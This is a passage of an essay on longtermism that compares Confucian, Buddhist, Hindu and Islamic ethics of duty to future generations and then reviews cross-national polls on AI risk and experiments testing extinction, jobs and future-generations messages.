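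Continuing the family line is a strong reason to prevent extinction, but a weak one for wanting the largest possible population. A couple with ten children hasn't continued the line five times as well as a couple with two. The article even treats having children as optional for people today.

Hu, in *Moral Motivation for Future Generations, Naturally*, thinks gratitude is not enough to motivate concern for future generations. Communities die out, and their successors may reject everything they stood for. Han Feizi, an early critic of the Confucians, for example, said only a fool would copy the ancient sage who taught people to live in nests. Someone who cares about the future because it will carry on her influence has less reason to care about people who, like Han Feizi, will be ungrateful for it.

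Hu therefore turns to Mencius's account of natural feeling. Mencius said that anyone who saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm and compassion, whoever the child's parents were. He also reminded King Xuan, who had pitied a suffering ox, that the king could feel the same pity for subjects he never saw. Hu compares those subjects with future generations, who are also remote from the people in power and can't make themselves heard. A child who falls into a well in the year 3000 will suffer as much as one who falls today, so this compassion has no obvious time limit.

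Hu doesn't claim that such feelings make future people a priority. Hu also objects that the parent-child model ignores conflicts between generations, such as those over who should get a scarce resource. A longtermist government would have to settle such conflicts.

### The objection from graded love

Confucians resolve some of these conflicts in a way that doesn't favour longtermism. Tiwald (2025), in *Reconciling Cosmopolitanism with the Ethics of Personal Relationships*, describes how Mencius and his successors understood "care with distinctions", often called graded love. A good person cares most about close family, then friends and more distant relatives, then the local community, and then strangers. Strangers still matter, and it would be wrong to take part in a genocide abroad, but they have a weaker claim to help.

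The ranking is basic for these Confucians, who don't favour their parents merely because this efficiently promotes everyone's welfare. Tiwald finds two arguments for the ranking in Mencius. One is that having a father means giving his interests special weight, so a man who cared equally about everybody would in a sense have no father. The other is that an ethic has to grow out of people's natural affections, which are strongest for those close to them.

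Other scholars give Confucianism a more impartial reading. *Partiality versus Impartiality in Early Confucianism* considers the idea that filial piety is moral training, after which a person should extend the same love to everyone. Sim (2023), in *Confucianism and Transgenerational Grounds for Justice*, also bases obligations to future generations on virtues that people first learn at home. But Mencius rejected a view much like the first. Yi Zhi said that care should begin with one's parents but be equal for everyone, and Mencius accused him of giving ethics two conflicting roots.

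Tiwald writes about living foreigners, but the same reasoning leads to an objection to longtermism. If a stranger alive today has a weaker claim on me than my mother does, so does a stranger born 500 years from now. The first longtermist premise, that people count equally whenever they live, then seems false.

Confucian ethics conflicts with longtermism less than it seems to, because a person can favor those closest to them without giving people less weight for living later. A Confucian could think that a stranger in 2500 matters as much as a stranger in Peru today.

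Graded love also can't defeat the longtermist argument if it only means giving distant people less weight. Suppose a woman gives each distant future person a thousandth of the weight she gives her mother. In the earlier example, a programme that cut the risk of extinction by one in a million saved 100 million future lives in expectation. By her weights, that would still matter as much as saving 100,000 people she valued as highly as her mother.

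To resist this conclusion, she has to deny that enough strangers can always outweigh her mother. Mencius gives her some support. When someone asked what the sage-emperor Shun would do if his father killed a man, Mencius answered that Shun would give up the empire like a worn-out shoe, carry his father away on his back and live in hiding. In Tiwald's modern version, his time and resources might do more good for a stranger than for his sister, but he doesn't think that would make it rational to help the stranger instead.

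In the same story, though, Mencius says Shun could not stop the judge from arresting his father. Shun gives up his office rather than use it to protect his family. A minister who sets a rule for millions of people is in a similar position, so graded love doesn't justify her putting her own parents first. It may still justify her putting her country first, since Tiwald thinks fellow citizens have a stronger claim than foreigners.

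Some Western philosophers also think it is permissible to care less about people in the far future. Riedener, in *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, argues that our lives would be less authentic and less meaningful if we cared as much about far-future people as about our contemporaries. In Riedener's view, this undermines the strongest versions of longtermism, but we should plausibly still do much more for the far future than we do now. Many Confucians could agree with both points.

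### A ban that would impoverish living parents

A Confucian and a strong longtermist may support the same policy until it becomes expensive. Suppose a company has engineered a microbe that fertilises rice fields cheaply, but has a one in a million chance of mutating centuries from now, destroying the world's crops and ending humanity. The Confucian wants the government to ban it because it could end her ancestors' line and countless others, while the longtermist wants the ban because 100 trillion future lives are at stake. If the ban would only reduce the company's profits, their different reasons hardly matter.

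Now suppose a million elderly farmers, including Mei's parents, depend on the microbe and couldn't afford enough food or medicine without it. This barely changes the longtermist's calculation, because the ban would save 100 million lives in expectation, far more than would be lost even if all the farmers died. The Blog of the APA's *Longtermism and Its Limits* (2025) describes a blunt version of strong longtermism in which the interests of future people always override those of the living.

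Mei would now oppose the ban, because backing it would mean letting her parents go hungry to remove a tiny danger to people she will never know. No number of future lives would make that acceptable to her. Greaves and MacAskill might not insist on the ban either, because they make exceptions for large personal sacrifices and serious moral constraints. If the government supported the farmers properly, Mei could back the ban again.

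She might also change her mind if the danger were much larger and closer. Mencius praised Yu, a legendary engineer who was so busy controlling great floods that he passed his own door three times without going in. Tiwald doubts that we can learn from the classical texts which modern emergencies would justify the same neglect of one's family. Yu was also saving people from a flood that had already come, so his example gives little support for neglecting one's family over a one in a million chance of a disaster centuries away.

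### Buddhist compassion and impermanence

Buddhists aim to develop lovingkindness and compassion for all beings, including animals, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics in Indian Buddhism*. The ideal of Mahāyāna, one of Buddhism's two main branches, is the bodhisattva, who has almost attained awakening but keeps returning to the cycle of rebirth to help others. Tricycle's *Buddhist Effective Altruism* calls the bodhisattva's vow about as long-term a commitment as there is.

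In *Buddhism and Utilitarianism*, Baker discusses an argument for impartiality by Śāntideva, an eighth-century Indian monk. Śāntideva held that other people's suffering is just like his own, and that nobody has a lasting self that could make his own special. He concluded that if any suffering is worth preventing, all of it is. The argument applies equally to suffering in the year 3000, so Mahāyāna Buddhists can accept the first longtermist premise more easily than Mencius could.

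Buddhists also teach that all things depend on one another. Christopher Schweitzer reports the Dalai Lama's view that people fail to act on climate change because they don't understand this interdependence, and that compassion should move them to protect future generations. *Do Future Generations have Rights to Natural Resources Utilized by Us* (Sirivaro, Pariyatrattanakunbundit and Sirisakko, 2025) uses Buddhist ethics to argue that future people have rights over the resources we use now.

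*Future generations and the metaphysics of the self* (2003) points out that belief in rebirth removes the non-identity problem. On this view, the people of 2300 already exist in some form, so a policy can affect how they will live but not whether they exist. By the same reasoning, a larger human population need not contain more beings, since some of the additional people might otherwise have been animals. Rebirth alone still doesn't give us a reason to help future people.

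Baker doubts that Buddhists would want to fill the galaxy with trillions of happy people. Buddhist ethics starts from *duḥkha*, the suffering and dissatisfaction that run through ordinary life, and aims to end it. Creating new beings so that they can overcome suffering too would be a strange way to pursue that aim. Baker also points out that on some traditional accounts the universe already contains infinitely many beings. No finite good deed could then increase total wellbeing, yet bodhisattvas vow to save everyone. This suggests to Baker that they aren't trying to maximise a total.

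Traditional Buddhists have another reason to doubt longtermist projects. Even if people turned Earth into a utopia, its inhabitants would eventually die and be reborn somewhere worse. Baker calls this the samsaric futility problem, after *saṃsāra*, the cycle of rebirth. On this view, help lasts only if it reduces delusion, craving and aversion. But the problem applies to a malaria programme as much as to preventing extinction, so it is not a reason to favour the present.

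The objection from impermanence is more specific to longtermism. In an early discourse, the Seven Suns, the Buddha describes a distant future when more and more suns appear until the earth burns up. He tells his monks this so that they will stop clinging to things that cannot last. A Buddhist who takes this seriously can't demand that humanity last forever, and might see the hope of settling the galaxy as another craving.

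This is a good objection to treating humanity's survival as the supreme goal, but a poor one to preventing a catastrophe. Buddhist doctors treat patients even though every patient eventually dies. Buddhists also traditionally consider human birth a rare and precious chance to attain awakening, which human extinction would take away. The Buddha said this chance was as rare as a blind turtle, surfacing once a century, happening to put its head through a yoke floating on the ocean.

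Śāntideva wrote that a compassionate person must cause one being's suffering if it "ends the suffering of many". A longtermist might cite this line to justify sacrifices by people alive now, but Śāntideva's example is a monk who accepts his own death, which is different from imposing hardship on others. According to Tricycle, it is hard to imagine a Buddhist disregarding present suffering for the sake of future beings, however many there may be.

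### The Hindu debt to ancestors

In Hindu tradition, a man is born with three debts. Harshananda, in *Ṛṇatraya (‘three debts’)*, finds these debts in Vedic texts such as the Taittirīya Saṃhitā. The man repays the gods through sacrifices, the ancient sages through study and self-discipline, and his ancestors by having sons and performing rites for the dead. According to *Three Debts*, he needs a son so that these rites continue uninterrupted. The debts bind only men from the three upper classes who have undergone a religious initiation.

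The Indian Philosophy Blog's *Three Debts and Five Sacrifices* (2020) contrasts the three debts with the five sacrifices, which remove blame for harm a person has done. A man owes the debts simply because he was born. Unlike duties based on gratitude, they hold even if his ancestors left him nothing to be grateful for.

Each debt covers only one generation. The son then inherits a debt of his own, so the line can continue indefinitely without anyone having to think beyond their own children. This can keep a ritual going, but it would do little about a danger that people have to prevent centuries in advance.

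The debt also gives no reason to want a larger population. In the Laws of Manu, an influential text on duty, a man's first son frees him from his debt to the ancestors, so any later sons, whom the text calls children of desire, repay nothing more.

The duty is mainly to a man's own line, but Dharmawiki's *Rna (ऋणम्)* cites a passage in the Mahābhārata, one of India's two great epics, that adds a fourth debt, to human beings in general. In it, Pāṇḍu, a king who can't father children, says that people repay this debt through kindness, and grieves that he cannot repay his ancestors. Strangers born centuries from now are human beings too, so a modern Hindu could argue that we also owe them kindness. But *Man as a debtor* warns that ancient India had no theory of debt as an ethical category, so this argument would be a new development of the tradition.

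In the Laws of Manu, a man who gives generously to strangers while his own family lives in misery has only a counterfeit virtue. He also does wrong if he seeks merit for the next world by harming the people he should support. Neither rule concerns future generations, but both would make it hard to justify neglecting hungry relatives for a remote benefit.

Hindu cosmology describes spans of time that even longtermists seldom use. In the traditional scheme, the world passes through four ages that together last 4.32 million years. We live in the last and worst of them, which has about 427,000 years left. After a thousand such cycles, or 4.32 billion years, the world dissolves, and later it forms again.

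If the world always returns, human extinction isn't final, and no dictator's rule could be permanent. This weakens the longtermist idea of a persistent state, but it makes little practical difference, because a catastrophe that lasted only until the end of the present age would still affect more than 10,000 generations. Belief in this cycle might also make people fatalistic, since things are supposed to get worse in this age whatever anyone does. But in the Mahābhārata, the elder Bhīṣma tells a new king not to doubt that the king makes the age, not the reverse.

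### Islamic trusteeship and the end of the world

Muslims who write about duties to the future often begin with two passages in the Qur'an. In one, God tells the angels that he will place a *khalifa* on earth. Many modern writers translate this word as "steward" or "trustee". In the other, the heavens, the earth and the mountains refuse a trust (*amana*) that God offers them, and human beings accept it. A trustee can't use up what belongs to someone else, so these writers conclude that people must leave the earth in good condition.

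The environmental reading is a reasonable development, but classical commentators generally understood the passages differently. Some took *khalifa* to mean a successor to earlier inhabitants of the earth, and many understood the trust as the duty to obey God.

The theologian al-Ghazali, who died in 1111, held that Islamic law aims to protect five things: religion, life, intellect, progeny and property. Jurists connected the protection of progeny mainly with the ban on adultery, which kept lines of descent clear. Extending this protection to people who will live thousands of years from now would go much further.

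An early political decision gives clearer evidence that the interests of future people could come before those of the living. After Muslim armies conquered Iraq in the 630s, many soldiers expected to divide its farmland among themselves. The caliph Umar refused, leaving the land with the farmers who worked it and taxing them to support the community. According to Abu Yusuf, an eighth-century jurist, Umar asked what would be left for later Muslims if the first generation divided the land and passed it to their heirs.

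Umar put future people's income ahead of a large gain for the soldiers, but he didn't let the soldiers starve. The future people he had in mind were also Muslims, who would live partly on taxes from a conquered population, so the case supports long-term planning for one's own community more clearly than equal concern for all descendants. In the Qur'an, believers who ask how to spend their money are told to give to parents, relatives, orphans, the needy and travellers, which suggests that Muslims too may put people close to them first.

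Muslim sources differ on population. In a well-known saying, the Prophet Muhammad encourages men to marry fertile women because he will take pride in his community's numbers. But al-Ghazali allowed couples to avoid conception, even if only to escape the hardship of supporting many children. He distinguished this from abortion and infanticide, which harm someone who already exists. If failing to create a person wrongs nobody, it is hard to see how the loss of trillions of possible lives could be the main thing wrong with extinction.

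Muslims believe that the world will end on a day known only to God, but this is a weak reason to think that trying to prevent the end is futile or presumptuous. Muslims also believe that God decides when each person will die, yet they go to doctors and look before crossing the road. In one saying, the Prophet tells a man who is holding a palm seedling when the last hour arrives to plant it if he can, even though nobody will ever eat the dates.

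Belief in God's control over the end of the world may affect how likely people think extinction is more than how much they value future lives. A Muslim could reasonably infer from the traditions about the last day that humans will still be alive when it comes, and therefore that no technology will wipe them out first. She would reject the longtermist estimate of the risk without disputing the value of future lives. But this belief does not rule out a disaster that kills billions of people, so she would still have a strong reason to prevent one.

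### How the traditions compare

These answers are rough, and believers could dispute every one of them:

| | How far duties reach | Do all descendants count equally? | Are more people better in themselves? | Can the far future outrank urgent need? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confucian (Mencius) | No fixed limit | No, closeness matters | No, continuity matters more | Rarely, if parents would suffer |
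| Buddhist (Mahāyāna) | Countless lifetimes | Yes, and so do animals | Probably not | Doubtful |
| Hindu (the three debts) | One generation at a time | No, one's own line comes first | No | No, dependants come first |
| Islamic | Until the last day | Disputed | Disputed | It can outrank gains, but probably not survival |

A longtermist could find allies in all four traditions for a policy that prevents extinction at a moderate cost. A Confucian could support it for her ancestors' sake, a Buddhist out of compassion and a Muslim as a trustee. But few of these allies would accept that the policy becomes vastly more important because trillions of people might live in other galaxies.

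### From old texts to present countries

A country's classical texts don't reliably predict what it will do or what its people think. Abe and colleagues warn that comparing whole cultures leads to overgeneralisation, and that differences within a culture are often greater than those between cultures. In ancient China, for example, Mencius defended graded love, the followers of Mozi attacked it, and Han Feizi thought it foolish to copy the ancients.

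Noema makes this kind of inference about AI. It reports that the existential risk of AI has caused much less panic in the East than in the West, and says this is probably because Chinese traditions don't put human beings at the centre of everything. Daoist stories are full of immortals, so an artificial superhuman being might seem less alarming. This could be part of the explanation, but it is a guess. A simpler reason, given in the same passage, is that many Chinese philosophers don't believe machines will become more intelligent than people.

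Modern history also complicates any appeal to tradition. *What Is the Meaning of Reproduction for Individuals* describes how Chinese intellectuals of the May Fourth Movement, about a century ago, condemned filial piety as backward. Many young people have since moved to cities far from their parents, and those born after 1990 tend to value personal freedom over family duty. From 1980 to 2015 the government limited most urban couples to one child, a policy one could not have predicted from the Book of Changes, which praises constant new life.

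Survey scores are also a poor guide to a tradition. Egypt ranks near the bottom on long-term orientation, but for centuries Egyptian Muslims gave land and buildings to religious endowments meant to support schools, hospitals and fountains forever. China ranks near the top, and people often credit Confucius, but Chinese parents may save because pensions are small and schools are expensive, not because of Confucian teaching.

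## Public opinion on AI risk and the effect of different messages

Pollsters can ask people in China or Kenya what they think about AI instead of inferring it from classical texts. Polls on AI now cover dozens of countries, but most ask about jobs, privacy or general worry, and very few ask people outside the West about human extinction.

### Where people worry most

Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) describes surveys of about 33,000 adults in 25 countries. Pew asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Across the countries, a median of 34% were more concerned, 42% felt both equally and 16% were more excited. About half of adults were more concerned than excited in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece, but only 16% were in South Korea.

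In a 2025 Ipsos poll across 30 countries, 52% of people agreed that AI products made them nervous, and 59% agreed that these products had more benefits than drawbacks (Stanford HAI, *AI Index Report 2026*). At least 11% agreed with both statements, so nervousness alone is weak evidence of whether people want less AI.

People in rich countries tend to be gloomier about AI than people in poorer ones. The research firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries in 2026. Zhang and Johnson report in *AI becomes a top global concern* that Americans and Canadians were the most negative about what AI would do to society. Nigerians were the most positive, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil. Many people in these four countries expect AI to bring economic growth, while people in rich countries worry more about losing office jobs.

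Hampson, Samson and Simpson (2025), in *Click, Trust, Rule*, found a similar divide among 13,515 internet users in 16 countries. They asked how far people trusted AI, and whether they agreed that "my government needs to do more to regulate AI":

| Region | Trust AI | Want their government to regulate more |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 76% | 86% |
| Latin America | 59% | 80% |
| Asia-Pacific | 57% | 81% |
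| Europe | 41% | 81% |
| North America | 31% | 80% |

The "Africa" sample consists of about 1,000 people in Kenya and South Africa. Those who trusted AI most also wanted the most regulation. Hampson, Samson and Simpson (2025), in *Ipsos Global Survey*, suggest that people welcome a new technology because they believe good government will hold it to account. Another possible explanation is that some people agree with most survey statements. Either way, large majorities everywhere wanted more rules, including in places where few people feared AI.

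Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries whether AI "requires regulation". Agreement was lowest in India and South Africa, though still substantial. The question's wording matters here too, because a South African who thinks AI needs only light rules could still want her government to do more if the country has hardly any at present.

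People can agree that AI needs rules without giving anything up, so Lundgren and Tallberg also had them choose between pairs of imaginary proposals. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave authority either to governments or to companies, and applied either nationally or internationally. The researchers varied these features at random to measure how much each one affected the choice. People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first, a gap about four times as large as for either of the other features.

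The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States and weaker in India. In China it was too small to distinguish confidently from chance. These proposals concerned AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, so people who voted for safety could have been worried about unfair dismissal or wrongful arrest rather than extinction.

Many of these opinions may also be unsettled. Pew found that only 14% of Indians and 12% of Kenyans had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with about half of people in Japan, Germany, France and the United States. Online polls can hide this low awareness because they reach people who already use the internet. Stanford HAI notes that in one online survey of workers, the Nigerians were disproportionately urban and educated. Pew avoided much of this problem by interviewing people face to face in India, Kenya and Nigeria.

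A longtermist who wants to slow AI down would therefore face the most resistance, on average, in the countries where people expect the most from it. These are often the countries that would be harmed most by losing the benefits. But people there also want governments to regulate AI, so they might accept outside testing of powerful systems far more readily than a halt.

Whether people accept rules on AI may depend on who makes them. Pew asked people whether they trusted various governments to regulate AI effectively. The share who trusted their own country ranged from 89% in India to 22% in Greece, and Americans were almost evenly divided. In the median country, 53% trusted the European Union, 37% the United States and 27% China. This is the closest these polls come to measuring sociological legitimacy, though trusting a government to regulate effectively isn't quite the same as believing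 it has a right to regulate.

### Polls on human extinction

Almost no pollster has asked the same question about extinction from AI in several countries. YouGov did so in August 2025, asking people in nine countries to pick the three likeliest causes of human extinction from a list. Depending on the country, 9–16% picked robots or AI and 53–65% picked nuclear war. All nine countries were Western, so the survey can't show whether the fear is limited to the West.

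The closest evidence from elsewhere is a 2024 poll by The Elders, a group of former world leaders. *Existential threats* reports that 60% of 10,659 people in the United States, South Africa, Brazil, India and Indonesia saw AI as a significant threat. More of them were worried about climate change (76%) and pandemics (71%). "Significant threat" could cover many kinds of harm, and some respondents may have had job losses in mind, since 81% were worried about automation taking jobs.

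The Elders also say that 79% of Chinese respondents think AI development should pause, but this figure shouldn't count as evidence without the original question. If true, it would be remarkable evidence that people outside the West want one of the strongest measures longtermists have proposed. However, it comes from a summary of other organisations' research, and The Elders name no survey, date or question for it. It also fits poorly with better evidence. In the Ipsos survey, China was among the countries most excited about AI, and Lundgren and Tallberg found no clear Chinese preference for safety over innovation. Chinese respondents were among the strongest supporters of regulation, but that is a much weaker demand than a pause.

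Americans have answered far more questions about extinction than anyone else. In 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 of them how concerned they were that AI would end the human race. In mid-2026, The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reported a poll of 3,008 registered voters. More polls followed in September 2026, after warnings from figures in the AI industry, including those in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) and Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The results differ widely:

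| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2023 | How concerned are you that AI will end the human race? | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Is it likely that AI will make humanity extinct? | 27% likely |
| The Express Tribune, September 2026 | How large is the risk that AI will destroy humanity? | About two-thirds at least moderate |
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Are you concerned about a threat from AI to human survival? | 73% concerned |

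These polls asked different questions, so they don't show that fear of extinction nearly tripled over the summer. Someone who has always thought there was a 3% chance that AI would kill everyone could truthfully say that they are concerned, and perhaps that the risk is moderate, since 3% is a lot for such an outcome. They would not say that extinction is likely. The same person, with the same view, could therefore count as fearful in one poll and unworried in another.

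People may also agree with statements that seem to conflict. Android Central (2025) describes a YouGov poll of 1,770 Americans in which most thought it likely that AI would one day destroy humanity, and 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. The two beliefs are compatible if people expect someone to use AI less intelligent than humans to cause the destruction. Quinnipiac found that Americans worried much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humanity. But many respondents probably judged each statement separately.

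YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares answers to the same question in 2023 and 2026. The share of American liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Support for protecting future generations has had little connection with politics in Europe or America. If fear of extinction from AI now depends on politics, a law based on that fear could lose its sociological legitimacy among half the population, even though both halves care about future generations.

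More Americans support particular AI policies than think AI is likely to cause extinction. Quinnipiac found that 86% favour independent safety standards for AI companies. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Many people who don't think extinction is likely must therefore support safety standards, which is consistent with people supporting the same policy for different reasons.

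### Believing in a danger without ranking it high

In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not put AI in their top two.

These figures imply that people who said AI would probably wipe out humanity were hardly more likely than other voters to treat AI as a major issue. If 27% thought extinction likely and 25% did so without ranking AI highly, only about 2% thought it likely and ranked AI highly. So roughly 7% of those who expected extinction put AI in their top two issues, compared with 5–6% of everyone else. The published percentages are rounded, so even this small difference may not be real.

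Someone who literally believed extinction was likely would surely rank it above petrol prices. Perhaps many respondents meant that it was likely in some distant century, or thought nothing could be done about it. Others may have had no firm view until the pollster asked. Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's polling, thinks danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. His poll gives some support for this. Voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering or manufacturing, where AI had already had the most effect.

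The priority people give AI also depends on how pollsters ask about it. In Public First's survey, just over a third of people across 15 countries ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. That is far more than 6%, but it is easier for an issue to count as a top concern for the next five years than as one of the two issues that matter most to a voter now. The survey also covered countries where many people expect AI to change their economies quickly.

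When few voters care much about an issue, politicians can ignore majority opinion at little risk, and companies and donors have more influence over policy. Critics of longtermism complain about this kind of influence. A government could truthfully say that most citizens approve of its AI safety law even if those citizens played no part in the decision. Their approval may also disappear once the law raises prices or delays a medicine, since nobody asked them to consider such tradeoffs.

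### Do warnings of extinction distract people?

Some critics say longtermists' warnings draw attention away from harms that AI is already causing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, all in the United States and the United Kingdom.

Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned people to four groups. One read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about present harms such as bias, and a third read about AI's benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten these from real headlines in a single newspaper style, so that differences in writing would not affect the results. The fourth group, the control, read no headlines. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were in the next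 ten years, and how serious they would be.

Headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a 1-to-5 scale, but didn't consistently lower concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read these headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a 1-to-10 scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The drop did not recur in the third and largest experiment. People thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

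This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, so that worrying about extinction leaves less for other harms. It is weaker evidence about politics, because the participants read a few headlines and answered at once, whereas political institutions have to divide limited time. If a parliamentary committee has six days for hearings on AI and spends five on extinction, it has one left for biased hiring software, even if every member is equally worried about both. Critics such as Crary are mainly concerned with what funders, companies and governments do, which this kind of experiment can't measure.

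### Jobs and children ahead of extinction

Warnings of extinction can make people more worried without making them act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

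Each person answered 15 questions. Every question showed four of the 18 messages, picked at random, and the person chose the most and the least compelling. This method, known as maximum difference scaling, stops people from rating every message highly. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall, and ranked last or second-last among most groups. It did slightly better among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth of the six themes.

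Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk. They take extinction seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want that theme to fail. But they want to mobilise the public, and they present their results as a guide for other campaigners. Someone who mainly fears extinction can honestly talk about jobs instead only if she thinks jobs are a sufficient reason for the policy.

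The method ranks messages against one another but doesn't measure whether any of them changes minds. Suppose a message about jobs persuaded 12% of readers to sign a petition, one about children 11% and one about extinction 9%. The extinction message would rank last, even though it persuaded many people. The ranking would be the same if the figures were 2%, 1% and 0%. A comparison with people who saw no message could distinguish the two cases, but the study had no such group.

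Three messages are also a small sample for judging a whole theme. One unpopular message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, lowered the average for mental health. Without it, that theme would have scored about zero, meaning that people picked its messages as best and worst almost equally often. Other messages about extinction might also have scored higher.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for why extinction messages failed. People avoid thinking about their own deaths, they underestimate how fast exponential growth can make AI more powerful, and they find it hard to engage with a danger nobody has experienced. The experiment tested none of these explanations. The first can't fully explain the failure, because nuclear war also reminds people of death, yet more than half of the people in YouGov's nine-country poll chose it as a likely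 cause of extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that people have seen pictures of Hiroshima, which supports their third explanation better than their first.

### A climate message about later generations

The best evidence on messages about later generations concerns climate change. Between June and August 2023, the Potential Energy Coalition surveyed 57,968 people online in 23 countries (Institute for Public Relations, *How Global Climate Change Messaging Shapes Public Perception*). The coalition, which promotes action on climate change, designed and analysed the survey with a Yale research programme and other partners (Hadwen, 2023, *Review of Later is Too Late report*).

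The coalition showed different groups different arguments and compared them with a control group that saw none. It counted the people who gave government action on climate the highest possible support, 5 on a scale from 1 to 5. Climate Advocacy Lab's *Later Is Too Late* gives the average results:

| Argument | Increase in strong support |
|---|---|
| Act urgently to protect future generations | 11 points |
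| Hold polluters accountable | 7 points |
| Build on progress already made | 3 points |

The argument about future generations did best in all 23 countries, which is very unlikely to be luck. The result in any one country could still be partly luck. For example, with about 2,500 people per country split into four equal groups, a four-point gap between two arguments would be within the margin of error.

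This is better evidence than most surveys provide that concern for later generations is widely shared, because the argument changed people's answers instead of just getting their agreement. It doesn't show that they care about the far future. Health Policy Watch quotes Jessica Lu, of the coalition, who describes the argument as a call to act "for our kids, for what we love", and parents who respond to it may be thinking of children who are already alive.

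We also can't assume that the climate results apply to AI. In the coalition's research, protecting the planet for future generations motivated people 12 times as strongly as job growth, whereas jobs came first in the test by Trippenbach and colleagues. These results don't conflict, because the climate campaigners were promising new jobs, while the AI messages warned people that they might lose theirs.

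### Why the two appeals may work differently

Messages about AI can appeal to our responsibility to future generations or to the danger that AI kills everyone. Longtermists often use both at once, but the first requires the audience to accept a moral duty, while the second requires them to believe the danger is real.

To accept a message about extinction, people have to believe the disputed prediction that AI could kill everyone. They can't check this themselves, so they have to trust the experts who say so. A message about future generations can depend on much weaker claims. Someone who doubts that AI will ever kill anyone may still worry that it will leave their grandchildren without work, or under a government that watches everything they do.

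An extinction message also presents the listener as a victim, who may prefer not to think about the danger if she believes she can do nothing about it, whereas a future-generations message presents her as someone with a duty to others and a chance to fulfil it. Many traditions describe people in this second way, as trustees of what their ancestors left them. The extinction message is newer to most people, but advocates could connect it to the same idea by saying that humanity's line must not end with us.

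Climate messages about descendants are easier to make persuasive than similar messages about AI, because most people already expect a hotter world to be worse for their descendants, while they disagree about the effects of AI. *People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026) reports that Public First asked whether AI would make things better or worse for the next generation. In what appear to be US figures, optimists outnumbered pessimists by 10 points in 2024, but pessimists were ahead by 4 points in 2026. People were still more hopeful about their own lives, with optimists ahead by 5 points. Americans may therefore be increasingly open to the idea that AI threatens their children's future.

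In Nigeria or India the same message could backfire. A mother in Kano whose village has no doctor may hope that AI will diagnose her children's illnesses. If a campaigner tells her to think of the next generation, she may conclude that AI should arrive sooner. The seven-country survey about banning a technology avoided this problem by telling people to assume the technology would harm later generations. A real campaign would first have to persuade them of that. An extinction message has an advantage here because people already see extinction as bad for their children.

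The messages about children in the American test also don't show whether people care about future generations. Much of their effect came from recent cases of teenagers who killed themselves after talking to chatbots, and a parent can want to protect a child from chatbots now without thinking about people who haven't been born yet.

### What a cross-cultural experiment would need

To compare the two appeals fairly, researchers would have to separate how bad an outcome is from whom it affects. An ordinary extinction message changes both at once, since it describes the worst possible outcome and usually stresses the deaths of people now alive. Four messages could pull these apart:

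| | Stress people alive now | Stress later generations |
|---|---|---|
| **Extinction** | AI could kill you and everyone you know | AI could end the human line, so no one comes after us |
| **Lasting harm without extinction** | AI could let a dictator take away your freedom | AI could let a dictator rule your descendants forever |

A fifth group should read something unrelated, so that researchers can tell whether any of the messages works. If the two messages in the right-hand column did best, concern for descendants would be what was persuading people, whereas if the two in the top row did best, it would be fear of extinction. Researchers could also vary which descendants the right-hand column mentions, from grandchildren to people living 10,000 years from now. If support fell as the descendants became more distant, the appeal would rest more on ordinary family feeling than on longtermism.

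Random assignment would also deal with the tendency, common in some countries, to give high marks to almost everything. If Indian respondents tend to give high marks whether or not they read a message, the difference between the two groups still measures the message's effect. Random assignment would not help if nearly everyone in the control group already gave the top mark, because a message could then barely raise the average. Researchers would need a question that fewer people would give the top mark, such as whether they would support a rule that delayed new medicines by two years.

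Such an experiment would have to be large. If about half of the control group supported a policy, it would take roughly 1,600 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point effect. With five groups, that means about 8,000 people in each country. Detecting an effect five points larger in Nigeria than in Germany would take about twice as many people in each country. Lundgren and Tallberg could use about 2,000 people per country partly because each person judged several pairs of proposals, and researchers could test messages the same way.

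The experiments on AI messages so far have covered only Americans and Britons, who are among the people most pessimistic about AI. A better experiment would include Nigeria, India, Indonesia and China, and interview people in person where many are offline. Local writers should draft the messages, because a phrase such as "the human line" may sound noble in one language and absurd in another. The researchers should also publish their predictions in advance and not be running a campaign that depends on the result.

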